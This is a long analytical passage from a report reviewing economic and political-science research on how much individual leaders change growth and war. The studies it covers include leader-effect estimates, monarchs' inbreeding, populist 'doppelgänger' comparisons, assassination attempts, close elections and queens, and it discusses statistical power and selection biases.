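The fraction γ (gamma) is included because a few decades of growth under other leaders are only a rough guide to how the country would grow under an average one. The comparison leaves out the leader's own years because some leaders were in power for much of the period the data cover. Robert Mugabe was in power for about two-thirds of the years of data on Zimbabwe, so subtracting the country's overall average would have removed about two-thirds of his own contribution.

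The other fraction, ψ (psi), is the share of the remaining difference that reflects the leader:

ψ = θ² ÷ [θ² + c²(1−γ) + σ²/T]

As before, θ measures the influence of leaders and σ measures the influence of luck, but T is now the leader's years in office. The new term, c, is the standard deviation of lasting differences between countries in the same region.

With values close to those Easterly and Pennings estimated (θ = 1.5, σ = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.57), ψ for a leader with four years in office is 2.25/(2.25 + 0.43 + 6.25), or about 0.25. So if a country grows four points a year faster than its region for four years, and its other leaders were average, the best estimate is that the leader contributed one point a year. The 95% range runs from about −1.5 to 3.5 points, so the leader may well have been bad for growth. After 20 years in office, ψ would be 0.57.

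Judging leaders by average growth in office can be less accurate than assuming that they are all equally good. Easterly and Pennings compared the two approaches using simulated histories in which they knew each leader's true contribution. The typical error was 3.2 percentage points when they used average growth and 1.5 points when they assumed that all leaders were equally good. Their own method, the best possible of its kind, reduced the error only to 1.28 points.

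### Few leaders stand out

Easterly and Pennings had complete growth data for 646 leaders who served at least three years. For 602 of them, the 95% range for the leader's estimated effect on growth included zero, so the data could not show whether they had helped or harmed it. Of the other 44, 26 stood out as good for growth and 18 as bad.

Seretse Khama, who led Botswana from independence in 1966 until his death in 1980, ranks highest. Growth per person averaged 9.6% a year under him, and the method attributes 3.25 percentage points of that to him. Raoul Cédras ranks lowest. He overthrew Haiti's elected president in 1991, which led to trade sanctions that severely damaged the economy.

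Many of the other names are surprising. Four Japanese prime ministers of the 1950s and 1960s are among the best, and Junichiro Koizumi, who took office in 2001, is among the worst, partly because the method compares him with those predecessors. Dwight Eisenhower and Richard Nixon are on the negative list, partly because the method groups the United States with Europe, which grew fast in their time. Deng Xiaoping, whom many people credit with China's rise, does not stand out. China's growth was very erratic, and it was also fast under most of his successors.

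If Deng's reforms caused the growth under later leaders, comparing him with those leaders understates his contribution. Easterly and Pennings acknowledge that they may give too little credit to leaders who permanently changed their countries. When they compared leaders only with their predecessors, the share who stood out was almost the same, at 6.5%. But a leader whose reforms raised growth mainly after he or she left office would still get little credit.

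In other ways the method can overstate a leader's effect, because it does not separate that effect from those of finance ministers, central banks or wars that the leader did not start. Emílio Médici of Brazil is on the positive list, although many people credit the growth of those years to his finance minister, Delfim Netto.

The list also depends on the data and on assumptions about timing. With an older version of the Penn World Table, the share of leaders who stand out falls from 6.8% to 3.7%, and different names appear. If leaders are assumed to affect growth after a year instead of immediately, the share falls to 5.1%. The finding that few leaders stand out is more reliable than any particular name on the list.

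In the 2025 journal version of the study, Easterly and Pennings also changed how they calculate the ranges. The 2020 version assumed that leaders' contributions follow a bell curve. Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, had shown that ranges based on this assumption can be much too narrow when it is wrong, and proposed ranges that do not depend on it. With this method, relatively few leaders still stood out, and many of them were still surprises.

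Sport offers a comparison, because coaches have a clear goal and frequent results. Berry and Fowler found strong evidence that coaches in American football affect how often their teams win. Yet they needed five seasons of results before they could say that any coach's record was probably not luck. Adam Walsh had the best first season on record in 1945, but someone did at least as well in 62% of simulated leagues where coaches made no difference. An American president faces re-election after four years, and the measure of success is much less clear.

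### The dispute over democracies

Berry and Fowler's shuffling test gave the same result as Jones and Olken's study, which detected leader effects on growth only in autocracies. By contrast, Easterly and Pennings found in 2020 that 16 of the 44 leaders whose effect on growth stood out (36%) governed established democracies, although leaders of established democracies made up only 27% of the sample.

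Part of the disagreement is about whether to measure the size of a leader's effect or its share of the variation in growth. In Easterly and Pennings's estimates, a leader one standard deviation above average adds 1.35 percentage points to annual growth in autocracies and countries that switched, and 1.04 points in established democracies. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. But luck moves growth more in the first group, with a standard deviation of 5.0 points compared with 2.6 in the second. Leaders therefore account for about 7% of the variance in growth within countries in the first group and 14% in the second, so a democratic leader may deserve a larger share of the credit for growth despite having less influence on it.

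With these figures, a leader who serves four years in a democracy would stand out if annual growth were about four percentage points higher than expected for the region and country. In an autocracy, growth would have to be almost 11 points higher than expected.

Easterly and Pennings have also changed their claim about democratic leaders. In a 2017 draft, they reported that leaders' effects could vary just as much in democracies as in autocracies, depending on the dataset and method. In the 2020 abstract, they wrote that non-democratic leaders were "no more likely" to stand out. By 2025, with the safer ranges, they had changed this to "not much more likely". All the researchers would probably now accept that leaders affect growth at least as much in autocracies as in democracies, but they still disagree about whether the effect in democracies is about one percentage point a year or close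 to zero.

If leaders had a one-point effect, accounting for 14% of the variance in democracies, Berry and Fowler's test would have had a good chance of detecting it, even with 35 countries rather than the full dataset. They found no sign of it. The results may differ because Easterly and Pennings treat luck in one year as unrelated to luck in the next. In Berry and Fowler's data, about a third of any unusual growth in a democracy carries over into the following year. By a rough calculation, that much persistence could by itself create an apparent leader effect of about one point. Easterly and Pennings subtract regional booms, which removes some of the persistence, so it may not explain their whole estimate. But Berry and Fowler shuffle whole terms, a method designed to guard against this error, which is a reason to trust them more on this point.

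Even if they are right, their test could miss an effect of a few tenths of a point a year. Democratic leaders also have less time. About 27% of them lose office each year, which implies a typical stay of under four years, compared with about 18 years for autocrats. More of what they do must therefore take effect after they leave, and neither method would count those effects as theirs.

Another possibility is that democracies choose between similar candidates. Parties and voters may reject most people who would manage the economy badly, leaving candidates who would perform about equally well. Berry and Fowler offer this interpretation, and note that leadership would still matter, because replacing the leader with a random citizen could do great damage. A third explanation is that democratic leaders do differ, but legislatures, courts and independent central banks prevent the differences from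 affecting the economy.

Governors differ in their effects on budgets and crime, even within the same party. That suggests elections don't produce near-identical leaders, and that leaders' differences affect what they control directly more than they affect the wider economy. But governors have no say over interest rates or trade policy, so their lack of influence on incomes is weak evidence about presidents.

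The two explanations differ on how much an unusual leader could change growth. If democracies look stable only because their candidates are similar, an outsider who won office could change growth as much as an autocrat does. If the reason is instead that legislatures and courts restrain leaders, even an outsider would change little as long as those bodies kept their power.

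## Do constraints make the choice of leader matter less?

If leaders do matter less in democracies, the reason could be that constraints limit them or that screening makes the candidates similar. European monarchs can help distinguish these explanations because nobody screened them. A king's eldest son usually inherited the throne regardless of ability, whether the country had a strong parliament or none. If able and incapable monarchs produced different results only where parliaments were weak, screening can't explain the difference between countries.

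In *History's Masters*, the economists Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025) carry out this test on rulers from the tenth to the eighteenth century.

### Inbreeding as a source of chance

Royals married their relatives for centuries, and many thought this kept the bloodline pure. Children of closely related parents are more likely to have intellectual disabilities, but this became known only in the twentieth century. The coefficient of inbreeding is the probability that a person's two copies of a gene both come from the same ancestor. It is 6.25% for a child of first cousins, 12.5% for a child of an uncle and niece, and 25% for a child of siblings.

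Carlos II of Spain had an inbreeding coefficient of 25.4%. Only part of that came from his parents being uncle and niece, and the rest came from marriages between relatives in earlier generations. He did not talk until he was four or walk until he was eight, Spain declined under him, and he died without an heir in 1700. Carlos III, who inherited the same throne in 1759, had a coefficient of 3.9%, and historians count him among the best rulers of his time.

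For a larger comparison, Ottinger and Voigtländer measured ability using the work of Frederick Adams Woods, a biology lecturer who in 1906 and 1913 published grades for the intellect of Europe's monarchs, based on histories and reference works. Of the 339 rulers in the data, from 13 states, Woods rated 123 as capable, 128 as incapable and 88 as neither. He also graded how each state fared during the reign, considering factors such as its finances, army, trade, and law and order.

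Woods may have called some kings able because their countries prospered. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore assigned their own grades to the rulers, with very similar results, and added two outcomes that don't depend on anyone's opinion: the change in the state's territory during the reign and the change in its urban population.

They then estimated the effect of ability in two steps, using 238 monarchs with known family trees. An increase of one standard deviation in inbreeding, about two-thirds of the level in a child of first cousins, lowered a ruler's ability by 0.314 standard deviations. It also lowered the state's performance by 0.253 standard deviations. If inbreeding harmed the state only by making the ruler less able, the effect of ability on performance is:

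0.253 ÷ 0.314 = 0.81

So a ruler one standard deviation more able improved the state's performance by about 0.8 standard deviations. By the same division, such a ruler left the state with 16% more territory and 14% more city-dwellers at the end of the reign. Abler rulers kept better order and sounder finances. They fought fewer foreign wars but won more of their battles. They gained city-dwellers mostly by acquiring cities, as the cities they already had grew no faster than under less able rulers.

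### Was it really the ruler?

The calculation fails if inbreeding and a state's troubles had a common cause. A struggling dynasty might have married its children to cousins for safety, and the next king would then have been both more inbred and heir to a weak state. To check this, Ottinger and Voigtländer excluded inbreeding due to the parents' own relationship, leaving only the part hidden further back in the family tree. The estimated effects were at least as large. A state's past performance also did not predict the ability of its next ruler.

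Inbreeding could also have harmed states by making rulers unstable as well as less intelligent. Ottinger and Voigtländer tentatively estimate that about three-quarters of the harm came through intelligence. Three-quarters of 0.81 is 0.61, almost the same as the 0.62 from a simple comparison of Woods's grades. Harm through either intellect or temperament would still show that the ruler mattered.

A harder problem is that an inbred king usually had relatives on neighbouring thrones, which could have affected wars and inheritances whatever his abilities. The results hold when Ottinger and Voigtländer control for conflict and leave out reigns affected by unions of crowns, but controls cannot fully rule out the influence of these family ties. At most a dozen states also have usable family trees, and standard formulas tend to understate the uncertainty with so few. Reassuringly, when Ottinger and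 Voigtländer randomly reassigned inbreeding among each state's monarchs, they rarely found effects as large as those in the real data.

The effect comes mainly from the most inbred 30% of rulers. The study is therefore better evidence that a badly impaired ruler could damage a state than that a brilliant one could transform it. Modern parties rarely nominate anyone as impaired as Carlos II.

Smith and Gray (2021), in *Looking for Leadership in Historical Context*, applied Berry and Fowler's shuffling test to European and English monarchs and ministers and found no evidence that they substantially affected economic growth. In the six states with usable income data, Ottinger and Voigtländer estimate that a ruler one standard deviation more able raised growth per person by only about 0.2 percentage points a year. A shuffling test would probably miss an effect that small, so the two studies conflict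 less than they appear to. Smith and Gray did find that Roman emperors affected the empire's borders, especially in defence. Both studies suggest that rulers before the industrial age had more influence on territory than on growth.

Even powerful monarchs inherited much of their foreign policy. *Mapping Diplomatic Representation in Europe* (2026) examines 63 changes of ruler between 1651 and 1712. More diplomatic missions than usual ended around a succession, but the set of states a country dealt with did not detectably change.

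### Where parliaments limited the monarch

To test Weber's claim, Ottinger and Voigtländer scored the limits on each monarch's power, year by year, on a scale from 1 to 7. England's score fell from 5 to 1 in 1629, when Charles I dissolved parliament and began to govern without it. They classed a ruler as constrained if the score averaged above 4 from ten to five years before the reign began. Because this period came before the reign, the ruler's own abilities could not have caused the limits.

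The table shows how much a state's territory and urban population changed when the ruler was one standard deviation more able.

| Method | Outcome | Unconstrained rulers | Constrained rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | Territory | +10% | 0% |
| Simple comparison | Urban population | +10% | +14% |
| Using inbreeding | Territory | +14% | −4% |
| Using inbreeding | Urban population | +16% | −7% |

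Neither of the negative figures is statistically distinguishable from zero. In three of the four rows, ability mattered a good deal when the monarch was free to act and not at all otherwise, as Weber claimed. England also fits his claim, since the link between the monarch's ability and the country's performance was about as strong there as in France and Spain before 1600 and disappeared afterwards. Ottinger and Voigtländer got similar results when they used the frequency of parliamentary meetings instead of their own scores. The ruler's ability stopped mattering where parliament met more than once every two years on average.

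The evidence is weaker than for the main result. In the second row, which covers more reigns than the two below it, constraints made no difference to the link between ability and urban population. Inbreeding also predicts ability poorly among constrained rulers, which makes the estimates in the last two rows imprecise. When Ottinger and Voigtländer related inbreeding directly to territory, more inbred rulers did slightly better than others where constraints were strong. No theory predicts that, so chance or some other difference between these states is probably affecting the estimates.

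Parliaments grew stronger mainly in north-western Europe, where trade was also growing, and a rich trading country might have coped better with a feeble king even without a strong parliament. The monarchs are still the best evidence that constraints themselves reduce a leader's influence, because neither the constrained nor the unconstrained ones had to win a nomination or an election.

### Are unconstrained leaders as often good as bad?

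If weak constraints only magnify the differences between leaders, autocracies should have unusually many excellent leaders and unusually many terrible ones. Admirers of Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore, often argue that a well-meaning autocrat can do what a parliament would block.

Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, counted the autocrats with unusually high and unusually low economic growth in data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. Even if 1,000 leaders had no effect on growth, a test with a 5% error rate in each direction would label about 50 of them good for growth and 50 bad by chance. They found that autocrats with unusually high growth were only about as common as chance would produce, while those with unusually low growth were significantly more common than that.

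Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 1965 to 1997, is one example of what can go wrong when nobody in a country can stop its ruler or his relatives. Average income fell by half or more while he amassed about $5 billion, and in 1977 his relatives took $71 million from the national bank.

Rizio and Skali also compared growth before and after each kind of autocrat took power. Growth in the first five or ten years under the apparently good ones was no higher than before, so they seem to have inherited a boom. This finding is fairly convincing because Rizio and Skali picked these leaders for their high growth, which should have made an improvement easy to find. Growth did fall after the bad ones took power, but picking leaders for low growth would tend to produce a fall even if they were just unlucky.

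It is not settled that autocrats who harm growth outnumber those who help it. Easterly and Pennings found slightly more leaders who stood out as good for growth than as bad, although they included democracies and compared leaders with others from the same country. Rizio and Skali's bad autocrats may also have governed places where war or state collapse would have kept growth low under any leader.

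Autocrats also vary in how constrained they are, and this seems to affect average growth. In a personalist regime, power belongs to the ruler rather than to a party, an army or some other organisation. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) found that whenever autocracies grew more slowly than democracies, the personalist ones accounted for the gap. Growth in dictatorships with stronger institutions was statistically indistinguishable from growth in democracies. The paper attributes the difference to some combination of low private investment, poor public services and conflict. If Rizio and Skali are also right, constraints prevent a good deal of harm without sacrificing much benefit.

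### When good leaders need a reason to try

Weber's claim assumes that leaders with more freedom will use their abilities more. Elections, though a constraint, may give able leaders a reason to use their abilities. In *Electoral incentive dynamics, leaders' capability, and economic performance*, Xiangyu Shi (2024) studied 135 countries between 1960 and 2010. He measured capability by counting how many of seven kinds of public post a leader had held before taking office, such as minister, legislator, local governor or military officer.

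Shi found that in democracies with term limits, each additional kind of experience a leader had was associated with about 0.8 percentage points of extra growth a year. The link was 55% weaker in a leader's last permitted term, when they could not be re-elected, and there was no link in countries without elections. So the institutional limits that stop bad leaders from doing damage may also help good leaders achieve more.

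The figures look too large, however. Three extra kinds of experience would add 2.4 points a year to growth, more than Easterly and Pennings would expect from a leader two standard deviations above average in an established democracy. To show that experience is the cause, Shi uses the distance between the leader's birthplace and the capital, arguing that people from far away need a longer career to reach the top. But they may also need more talent, which would raise growth by itself. And an autocrat's long list of posts may reflect loyalty to a previous ruler, so the lack of a link between experience and growth in autocracies does not show that the choice of autocrat is unimportant.

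### Leaders who weaken the constraints

Leaders can weaken the constraints on them by packing courts, intimidating newspapers and ignoring legislatures, although this report has so far treated constraints as part of the structure. A researcher who sorts countries by the strength of their institutions may therefore attribute the effects of a leader's actions to structure.

*Populist Leaders and the Economy* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2023) studies leaders who often do this. It defines populists as politicians who divide society into "the people" and "the elites" and claim that they alone represent the people. Drawing on 770 books, chapters and articles, it identifies 51 populist presidents and prime ministers among almost 1,500 leaders in 60 countries since 1900. The definition concerns rhetoric rather than policy, so it includes both Hugo Chávez of Venezuela and Junichiro Koizumi of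 Japan.

Populists often take over after a crisis, so comparing their countries with an average country would be unfair. Funke and colleagues therefore built a comparison country, or "doppelgänger", for each case. An algorithm looks for a weighted mix of countries without populist leaders whose national income followed the same path as the populist's country over the 15 years before the populist took office. The best match might be 50% country A, 30% country B and 20% country C. If those three economies grow by 20%, 10% and 30% over the next 15 years, the doppelgänger grows by 10 + 3 + 6 = 19%. If the populist's country grows by 9%, the estimated loss is ten percentage points of growth.

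The average result was close to that. After 15 years, income per person was about 10% lower than in the doppelgänger, or 0.7 percentage points of growth lost a year. The gap was small for the first two or three years, so a populist could face re-election before much of the loss was visible. Income fell short under both left-wing and right-wing populists, though left-wing populists accounted for most of the loss.

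The method assumes that the country would have kept pace with its doppelgänger under another leader. The pairs were alike in ways the algorithm had not tried to match, including inflation, the recent decline of their institutions and the frequency of banking crises. When Funke and colleagues repeated the analysis as if populists had come to power in other countries, the average gap was only a quarter to a third as large. But public anger or a divided society might bring a populist to power and also slow later growth, and neither check can rule that out.

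In *A Comment on "Populist Leaders and the Economy"* (2024), Chuang, Holian and colleagues reproduced the results of a simpler part of the study, which compares growth after populists take office with growth in other years. The results barely changed when they altered the coding of populists' terms in office. But the main analysis starts in 1945, and including the years from 1915 to 1945 cut the estimated loss of growth over the first five years from 0.97 to 0.43 percentage points a year. The smaller figure could easily be due to chance.

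Funke and colleagues also found that judicial independence, press freedom and other checks on the government declined under populists. Populists spent an average of eight years in office over their careers, compared with four for other leaders. Of the 58 populist terms that had ended by 2020, only 20 ended through an election or a term limit. *Lessons from Populism in Latin America* (Magud, Spilimbergo and Werner, 2026) also concludes that populists in the region weakened institutions over the past 55 years. It adds that their time in office depended on conditions abroad, especially the price of the country's exports relative to its imports. A commodity boom can thus give a leader more time to weaken the courts.

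Nobody has shown how much of the 10% loss comes from weaker institutions rather than from tariffs, debt or inflation. But a leader who removes constraints also affects how much the choice of the next leader matters.

### Screening before office

The political scientist Gautam Mukunda argues that how leaders reach office matters as well as the limits they face there. *The paths of glory* (2011) describes two stages. In the first, parties and long political careers usually weed out unusual candidates, leaving candidates so alike that replacing the winner with the runner-up would change little. Mukunda calls leaders who come through this process "filtered". Occasionally someone reaches office without this screening, and such an "unfiltered" leader may do things that no rival would have done. In the second stage, constraints determine how much the leader's differences from those rivals affect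 the country. Mukunda expects unfiltered leaders to be excellent more often and disastrous more often than filtered ones, but not better on average.

Britain in 1940 supports the theory. Mukunda classes Neville Chamberlain, who rose through the usual ranks, as filtered, and argues that his policy of appeasing Germany was close to what other possible prime ministers would have done. When Chamberlain's preferences differed from those of the alternatives, policy followed theirs. Churchill, whom Mukunda classes as unfiltered, then imposed preferences that his rivals did not share. Both men answered to the same parliament, so formal constraints cannot explain the contrast, but the military situation had also changed enormously.

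Mukunda also tested the theory using historians' rankings of American presidents and found that unfiltered presidents were over-represented among both the best and the worst. According to the interview *Gautam Mukunda of Harvard explains the secret to being a better leader*, chance would produce a pattern this strong only about three times in 10,000.

That rules out luck but not the selection problem. Outsiders may be more likely to win when the established parties are falling apart, as they were when Abraham Lincoln was elected in 1860, and such times give any president more chances for greatness or failure. Historians may also rank presidents partly by the events they faced. Mukunda's further cases don't help, because he chose eight leaders already famous for their influence and found that all eight were unfiltered, whereas a fair test would also count the outsiders who changed nothing.

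The label is not much help in choosing between candidates, either. In a Fortune interview before the 2012 election, *Do presidents need experience* (2012), Mukunda called Mitt Romney an "extraordinarily high-variance choice" but said Barack Obama had also been unfiltered when he first won. A prediction that someone will do either very well or very badly is also hard to refute from a single presidency.

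Screening may also produce better leaders on average, as well as more similar ones. Shi, Xi and Yao (2022), in *Varieties of Experiences*, used leaders' birthplaces and close elections to study the effect of varied public-sector experience, and concluded that it improves economic performance. If so, outsiders would perform worse on average as well as less predictably. Mukunda recommends choosing an outsider mainly when a country or company is already desperate, such as a country about to lose a war, or when the possible losses are small and the possible gains very large.

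## Do leaders change whether countries go to war?

A president or monarch has little direct control over economic growth but can often order an attack, so leaders might matter more for war than for growth. Jones and Olken's study of leaders' natural deaths found no effect on armed conflict, but it had too few cases to rule one out. Later studies have used other events that depend partly on chance: whether assassination attempts succeed, who wins close presidential elections, and the sex of royal children.

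### Assassination attempts

*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) treats whether an assassination attempt succeeded as a matter of chance. It covers 298 attempts on the lives of national leaders between 1875 and 2004, 59 of which killed the leader. It leaves out the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, which set off the First World War, because he was heir to a throne and did not yet hold power.

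On 8 November 1939, a bomb exploded in a Munich beer hall 13 minutes after Adolf Hitler had left. Fog had ruled out a flight back to Berlin, so he had cut his speech short to catch a train. The fog had nothing to do with Germany's politics or its army, so his survival was close to random.

Whether an assassination attempt succeeds is not entirely random. Competent secret police arrest plotters before anyone fires a shot, and countries with such police differ from others in many ways. Jones and Olken therefore concentrated on 251 attempts in which the attacker used the weapon. They also accounted for the type of weapon, since guns kill their targets more often than bombs do. Armoured cars and good surgeons could still save leaders in richer countries more often, but that is a much smaller problem than those created by comparing countries at war with countries at peace.

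The clearest result is that countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was killed than after a failed attempt on one, or about one extra move for every eight autocrats killed. The change tended to last. Some of the gap may arise because autocrats who survive an attack become more repressive. Killing the leader of a democracy had no comparable effect.

The killing of a leader tended to intensify small conflicts, those with fewer than 1,000 battle deaths a year, but seemed to hasten the end of larger wars. A death during a minor insurgency may leave a power vacuum that armed groups exploit, or a successor too insecure to compromise, whereas in a major war the dead leader may have been the main obstacle to peace.

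These results are much more fragile than the one on democracy. The data on small conflicts begin in 1946, and only some of the attempts since then took place in countries with a small conflict under way, so the finding rests on a fraction of the 59 deaths. The evidence on major wars is weaker still and varies with the list of wars and the measure of intensity used. In summarizing the study, Jones and Olken claimed an effect only on small conflicts. Dividing the attempts by the state of the fighting also makes a pattern more likely to appear by chance.

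An assassination may also provoke reprisals or encourage rebels, whoever takes over. If fighting then intensifies, the cause could be the killing itself rather than any difference between the dead leader and the successor. Elections avoid this problem because the outcome is peaceful and lawful whichever candidate wins.

### Close presidential elections

Right-wing candidates are often thought more likely to use force, and *Is There a War Party?* (Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager, 2018) found that electing them made countries more aggressive. Voters may turn to the right because their country already faces a threat, so the paper compared presidential elections that the right barely won with elections that it barely lost.

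They also compared narrow wins by the governing party with narrow wins by its challengers. Countries that elected a challenger were much more likely to start a military dispute, especially in the new leader's first year. (Researchers use "militarised dispute" for any threat, display or use of force between states, so most disputes fall far short of war.)

Every winner is counted in both comparisons, so one effect can be mistaken for the other. Suppose a country with a left-wing government has a 10% chance of starting a dispute in the year after an election if the government is re-elected. Suppose also that a right-wing winner adds 5 percentage points and a change of governing party adds 10.

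| Winner | Governing party stays | Challenger takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 10% | 20% |
| Right | 15% | 25% |

If the right was the challenger in half of the close elections, comparing its narrow wins with its narrow losses gives the correct effect of ideology, 5 points. If it was the challenger in 80% of them, the risk averages 23% after right-wing wins and 12% after left-wing wins. The apparent effect of ideology is then 11 points, but 6 of those points come from the change of party.

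The two effects also have different implications for a voter. If leaders on the right are more willing to use force, that should last as long as the right is in office. The challenger effect is strongest in the first year, and a challenger who wins becomes the incumbent at the next election, so the effect gives voters little information about which party is more warlike in the long run. Bertoli and colleagues note that other research also finds that states become more aggressive after major changes of leadership. New leaders may want to reverse their predecessors' policies or look tough early on, or they may simply make more mistakes. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations. It also can't separate the effect of a new party from that of a new person, because the governing party's candidate is often the sitting president.

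Both estimates are uncertain because few presidential elections are close enough to count as a toss-up and most presidents start few disputes. The direction of each effect is better supported than its size. The challenger effect looks larger, but the difference between the two estimates is even less precise than either one.

### Queens and kings

Monarchies offer longer records, and chance affected who ruled them in a different way. In *Queens*, Dube and Harish (2020) asked whether European states were more peaceful under female rulers. Their main data cover 193 reigns from 1480 to 1913, and queens ruled in fewer than one in five.

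A royal family or its nobles might have accepted a queen only when the country was safe, or only when it was desperate, so simply comparing queens with kings would be misleading. Dube and Harish therefore used two accidents of birth. Where sons took precedence over daughters, a monarch whose first child was a boy was less likely to be succeeded by a woman. A monarch with a sister was more likely to be succeeded by a woman, because the crown could pass to his sister if he left no heir. Ulrika Eleonora became queen of Sweden this way after her brother, Charles XII, died in 1718. Large families are more likely to include a sister, so a fair comparison also has to allow for the number of siblings.

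The calculation works like the one Ottinger and Voigtländer used for inbreeding. Suppose queens follow 30% of monarchs whose first child was a girl and 10% of those whose first child was a boy. Suppose also that states are at war in 8 percentage points more years after a first-born girl. If the girl's birth affected war only by making a queen more likely, the effect of having a queen is:

8 ÷ (30 − 10) = 0.4, or 40 percentage points

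The actual estimate was close to this invented one, with states about 39 percentage points more likely to be at war in a given year under a queen than under a king. That is a very large effect, since the states in the data were at war in roughly 30% of years.

Dividing by a small number also magnifies errors. In the example, if a first-born girl raised the risk of war by 2 points for some reason other than making a queen more likely, the estimate would be 10 points too high. For example, a king without a son might leave the throne to a nephew or cousin whose claim others rejected, which could lead to war even though no queen ruled. Disputes over a woman's own right to inherit are harder to classify. When Maria Theresa inherited the Habsburg lands in 1740, Prussia invaded Silesia and other powers contested her inheritance. That war depended on who the ruler was, but it does not show that she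 wanted to fight.

Other states attacked single queens more often than single kings, which suggests that they saw an unmarried queen as an easy target. Married queens attacked other states more often than married kings did. Dube and Harish attribute this to the division of labour. A queen could put her husband in charge of armies or finances, as Maria Theresa did when she made hers co-regent, whereas kings seldom gave their wives such roles. A couple that shared the work could pursue a more ambitious foreign policy.

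The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the overall effect, because queens did not marry at random. A queen might have married to gain an ally for a war she already expected. If the explanation is right, the difference between queens and kings came from what rival rulers believed about women and from what husbands and wives could do at court, and had little to do with temperament. We can infer little about a female president today from those beliefs or court roles.

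It also shows that a leader effect need not come from the leader's decisions. A neighbour might invade because it thinks the new ruler is weak, when it would not have invaded under someone it thought was stronger, even if both rulers would have governed identically.

### What leaders' biographies can and cannot show

Most research on leaders and war does not rely on chance events. In *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), the political scientists Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis studied the life histories of more than 2,400 leaders who held power between 1875 and 2004. Leaders who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were especially likely to start conflicts, as were former rebels. One interpretation is that the first group learned to see force as a normal tool without learning the harm it does, and that successful rebels learned that taking risks can work.

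A country with hostile neighbours drafts more of its young men, so more of its politicians have served in the military. It is also more likely to fight, whoever leads it. Former rebels come to power in countries that have just had a civil war or a revolution, and their neighbours may be arming the losing side. Researchers can control for known rivalries and past wars, but not for everything that voters, generals or party officials knew about the dangers ahead when they chose a leader.

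*Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* examined more than 100,000 observations of pairs of states between 1875 and 2002. It found that older leaders were generally more likely to start military disputes and to escalate them, but that the pattern reversed in personalist regimes.

*Leader age and international conflict* (Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager, 2024) examined close elections in democracies between candidates of very different ages. Countries were much less likely to engage in military conflict when the older candidate narrowly won than when the younger one did.

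They suggest that a simple comparison could mislead because wary voters may prefer an older leader when they expect trouble. In the invented example below, dangerous and calm times are equally common, and an older leader reduces the risk of conflict by 5 percentage points in both.

| Times | Risk under a younger leader | Risk under an older leader | How often voters choose the older candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
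| Dangerous | 30% | 25% | 80% |
| Calm | 10% | 5% | 20% |

Older leaders have an average risk of war of 21%, compared with 14% for younger leaders, because older leaders spend most of their terms in dangerous times. Comparing the averages would wrongly suggest that age makes leaders more warlike, and more observations would not correct the mistake.

Selection may not fully explain the conflicting results. The earlier study included autocracies, where an old ruler has often survived decades of violent politics, while the study of close elections covered only democracies. The two also measured different outcomes, since engaging in a conflict includes being attacked. Age might actually have different effects in different political systems, as the reversal in personalist regimes suggests.

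The close-election result is also ambiguous because older candidates may be more experienced, belong to a generation that remembers a particular war, or be sitting presidents. If younger candidates are more often challengers, part of the age effect could be the challenger effect. Term limits may also prevent sitting presidents who win from running again, and Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder (2013), in *War and the Reelection Motive*, tested whether such limits affect conflict.

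To support the idea that age itself matters, Bertoli and colleagues cite research in psychology and criminology. Crime falls steadily from early adulthood into old age, and older people are more willing to withdraw from personal conflicts. They also list young conquerors such as Alexander the Great and Napoleon, but this is much weaker evidence because the list leaves out young rulers who did not go to war. Franz Josef of Austria is a better illustration because two people of very different ages disagreed about the same decision. At 23, he broke with Russia during the Crimean War, against the strong advice of the 80-year-old statesman Metternich. The resulting rivalry in the Balkans helped bring about the First World War, which Franz Josef entered at 83.

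The effect of age was much larger in presidential democracies where one party controlled both the presidency and the legislature. That fits the evidence from Europe's monarchs, whose abilities mattered most where parliaments were weak. But the effect was also larger in more consolidated democracies, where one would expect leaders to be more constrained. Bertoli and colleagues suggest that leaders there are more secure in office and so freer to do what they want. Both explanations are reasonable, but if either weaker constraints or firmer institutions can account for a larger effect, almost any pattern can be explained. Each estimate is also less certain because it uses only part of an already small set of close elections.

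### How large are the effects on war?

Together, these studies make it hard to argue that wars depend only on structure. The success or failure of assassination attempts, narrow election results and the sex of royal children have little in common, but all seem to have changed how much countries fought. Ottinger and Voigtländer's finding that abler monarchs fought fewer foreign wars also suggests that leaders matter. The size of the effects is much less clear.

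The main difficulty is that wars are rare. Researchers studying economic growth get a new figure for every country each year, while those studying war have mostly years in which nothing happened. Suppose a typical leader has a 2% chance of entering a war in any year, or about 8% over a four-year term. Suppose also that a researcher has data on 100 close elections between a cautious candidate and a more aggressive one, and that each type won 50. The table shows how likely a simple comparison of the two groups is to find a statistically significant difference in the right direction or the wrong one.

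| Yearly risk under the aggressive leader | Risk over a four-year term | Chance of a significant result with 100 elections | Elections needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (a quarter higher) | 10% | 6% | About 7,100 |
| 4% (double) | 15% | 21% | About 590 |
| 8% (four times as high) | 28% | 79% | About 100 |

If aggressive leaders raised the risk of war by a quarter, the study would be almost useless, since chance alone would produce a significant result 5% of the time. Yet a quarter more wars would be a terrible result of choosing the wrong leaders. The study would usually miss even a doubling of the risk. A real close-election study is less likely to detect an effect than the table shows, because it has to estimate the jump in risk at a vote margin of zero, not just compare two averages. Studies of militarised disputes are more likely to detect an effect, because disputes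 are more common than wars, but most disputes matter much less.

Small samples also exaggerate the effects they detect. In the second row, the true difference over a term is about 7 percentage points, but only an estimate of 12 points or more would be statistically significant. Anyone who saw only the significant results would think the effect was at least 1.7 times as large as it is.

A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *No, I don't believe that claim based on regression discontinuity analysis that* (2020), criticizes a close-election study of how long politicians live. The study estimated that winning office added 5 to 10 years to a candidate's life, although even one extra year would be a large effect. If an estimate that large is only two or three standard errors from zero, the study had essentially no chance of detecting an effect of believable size.

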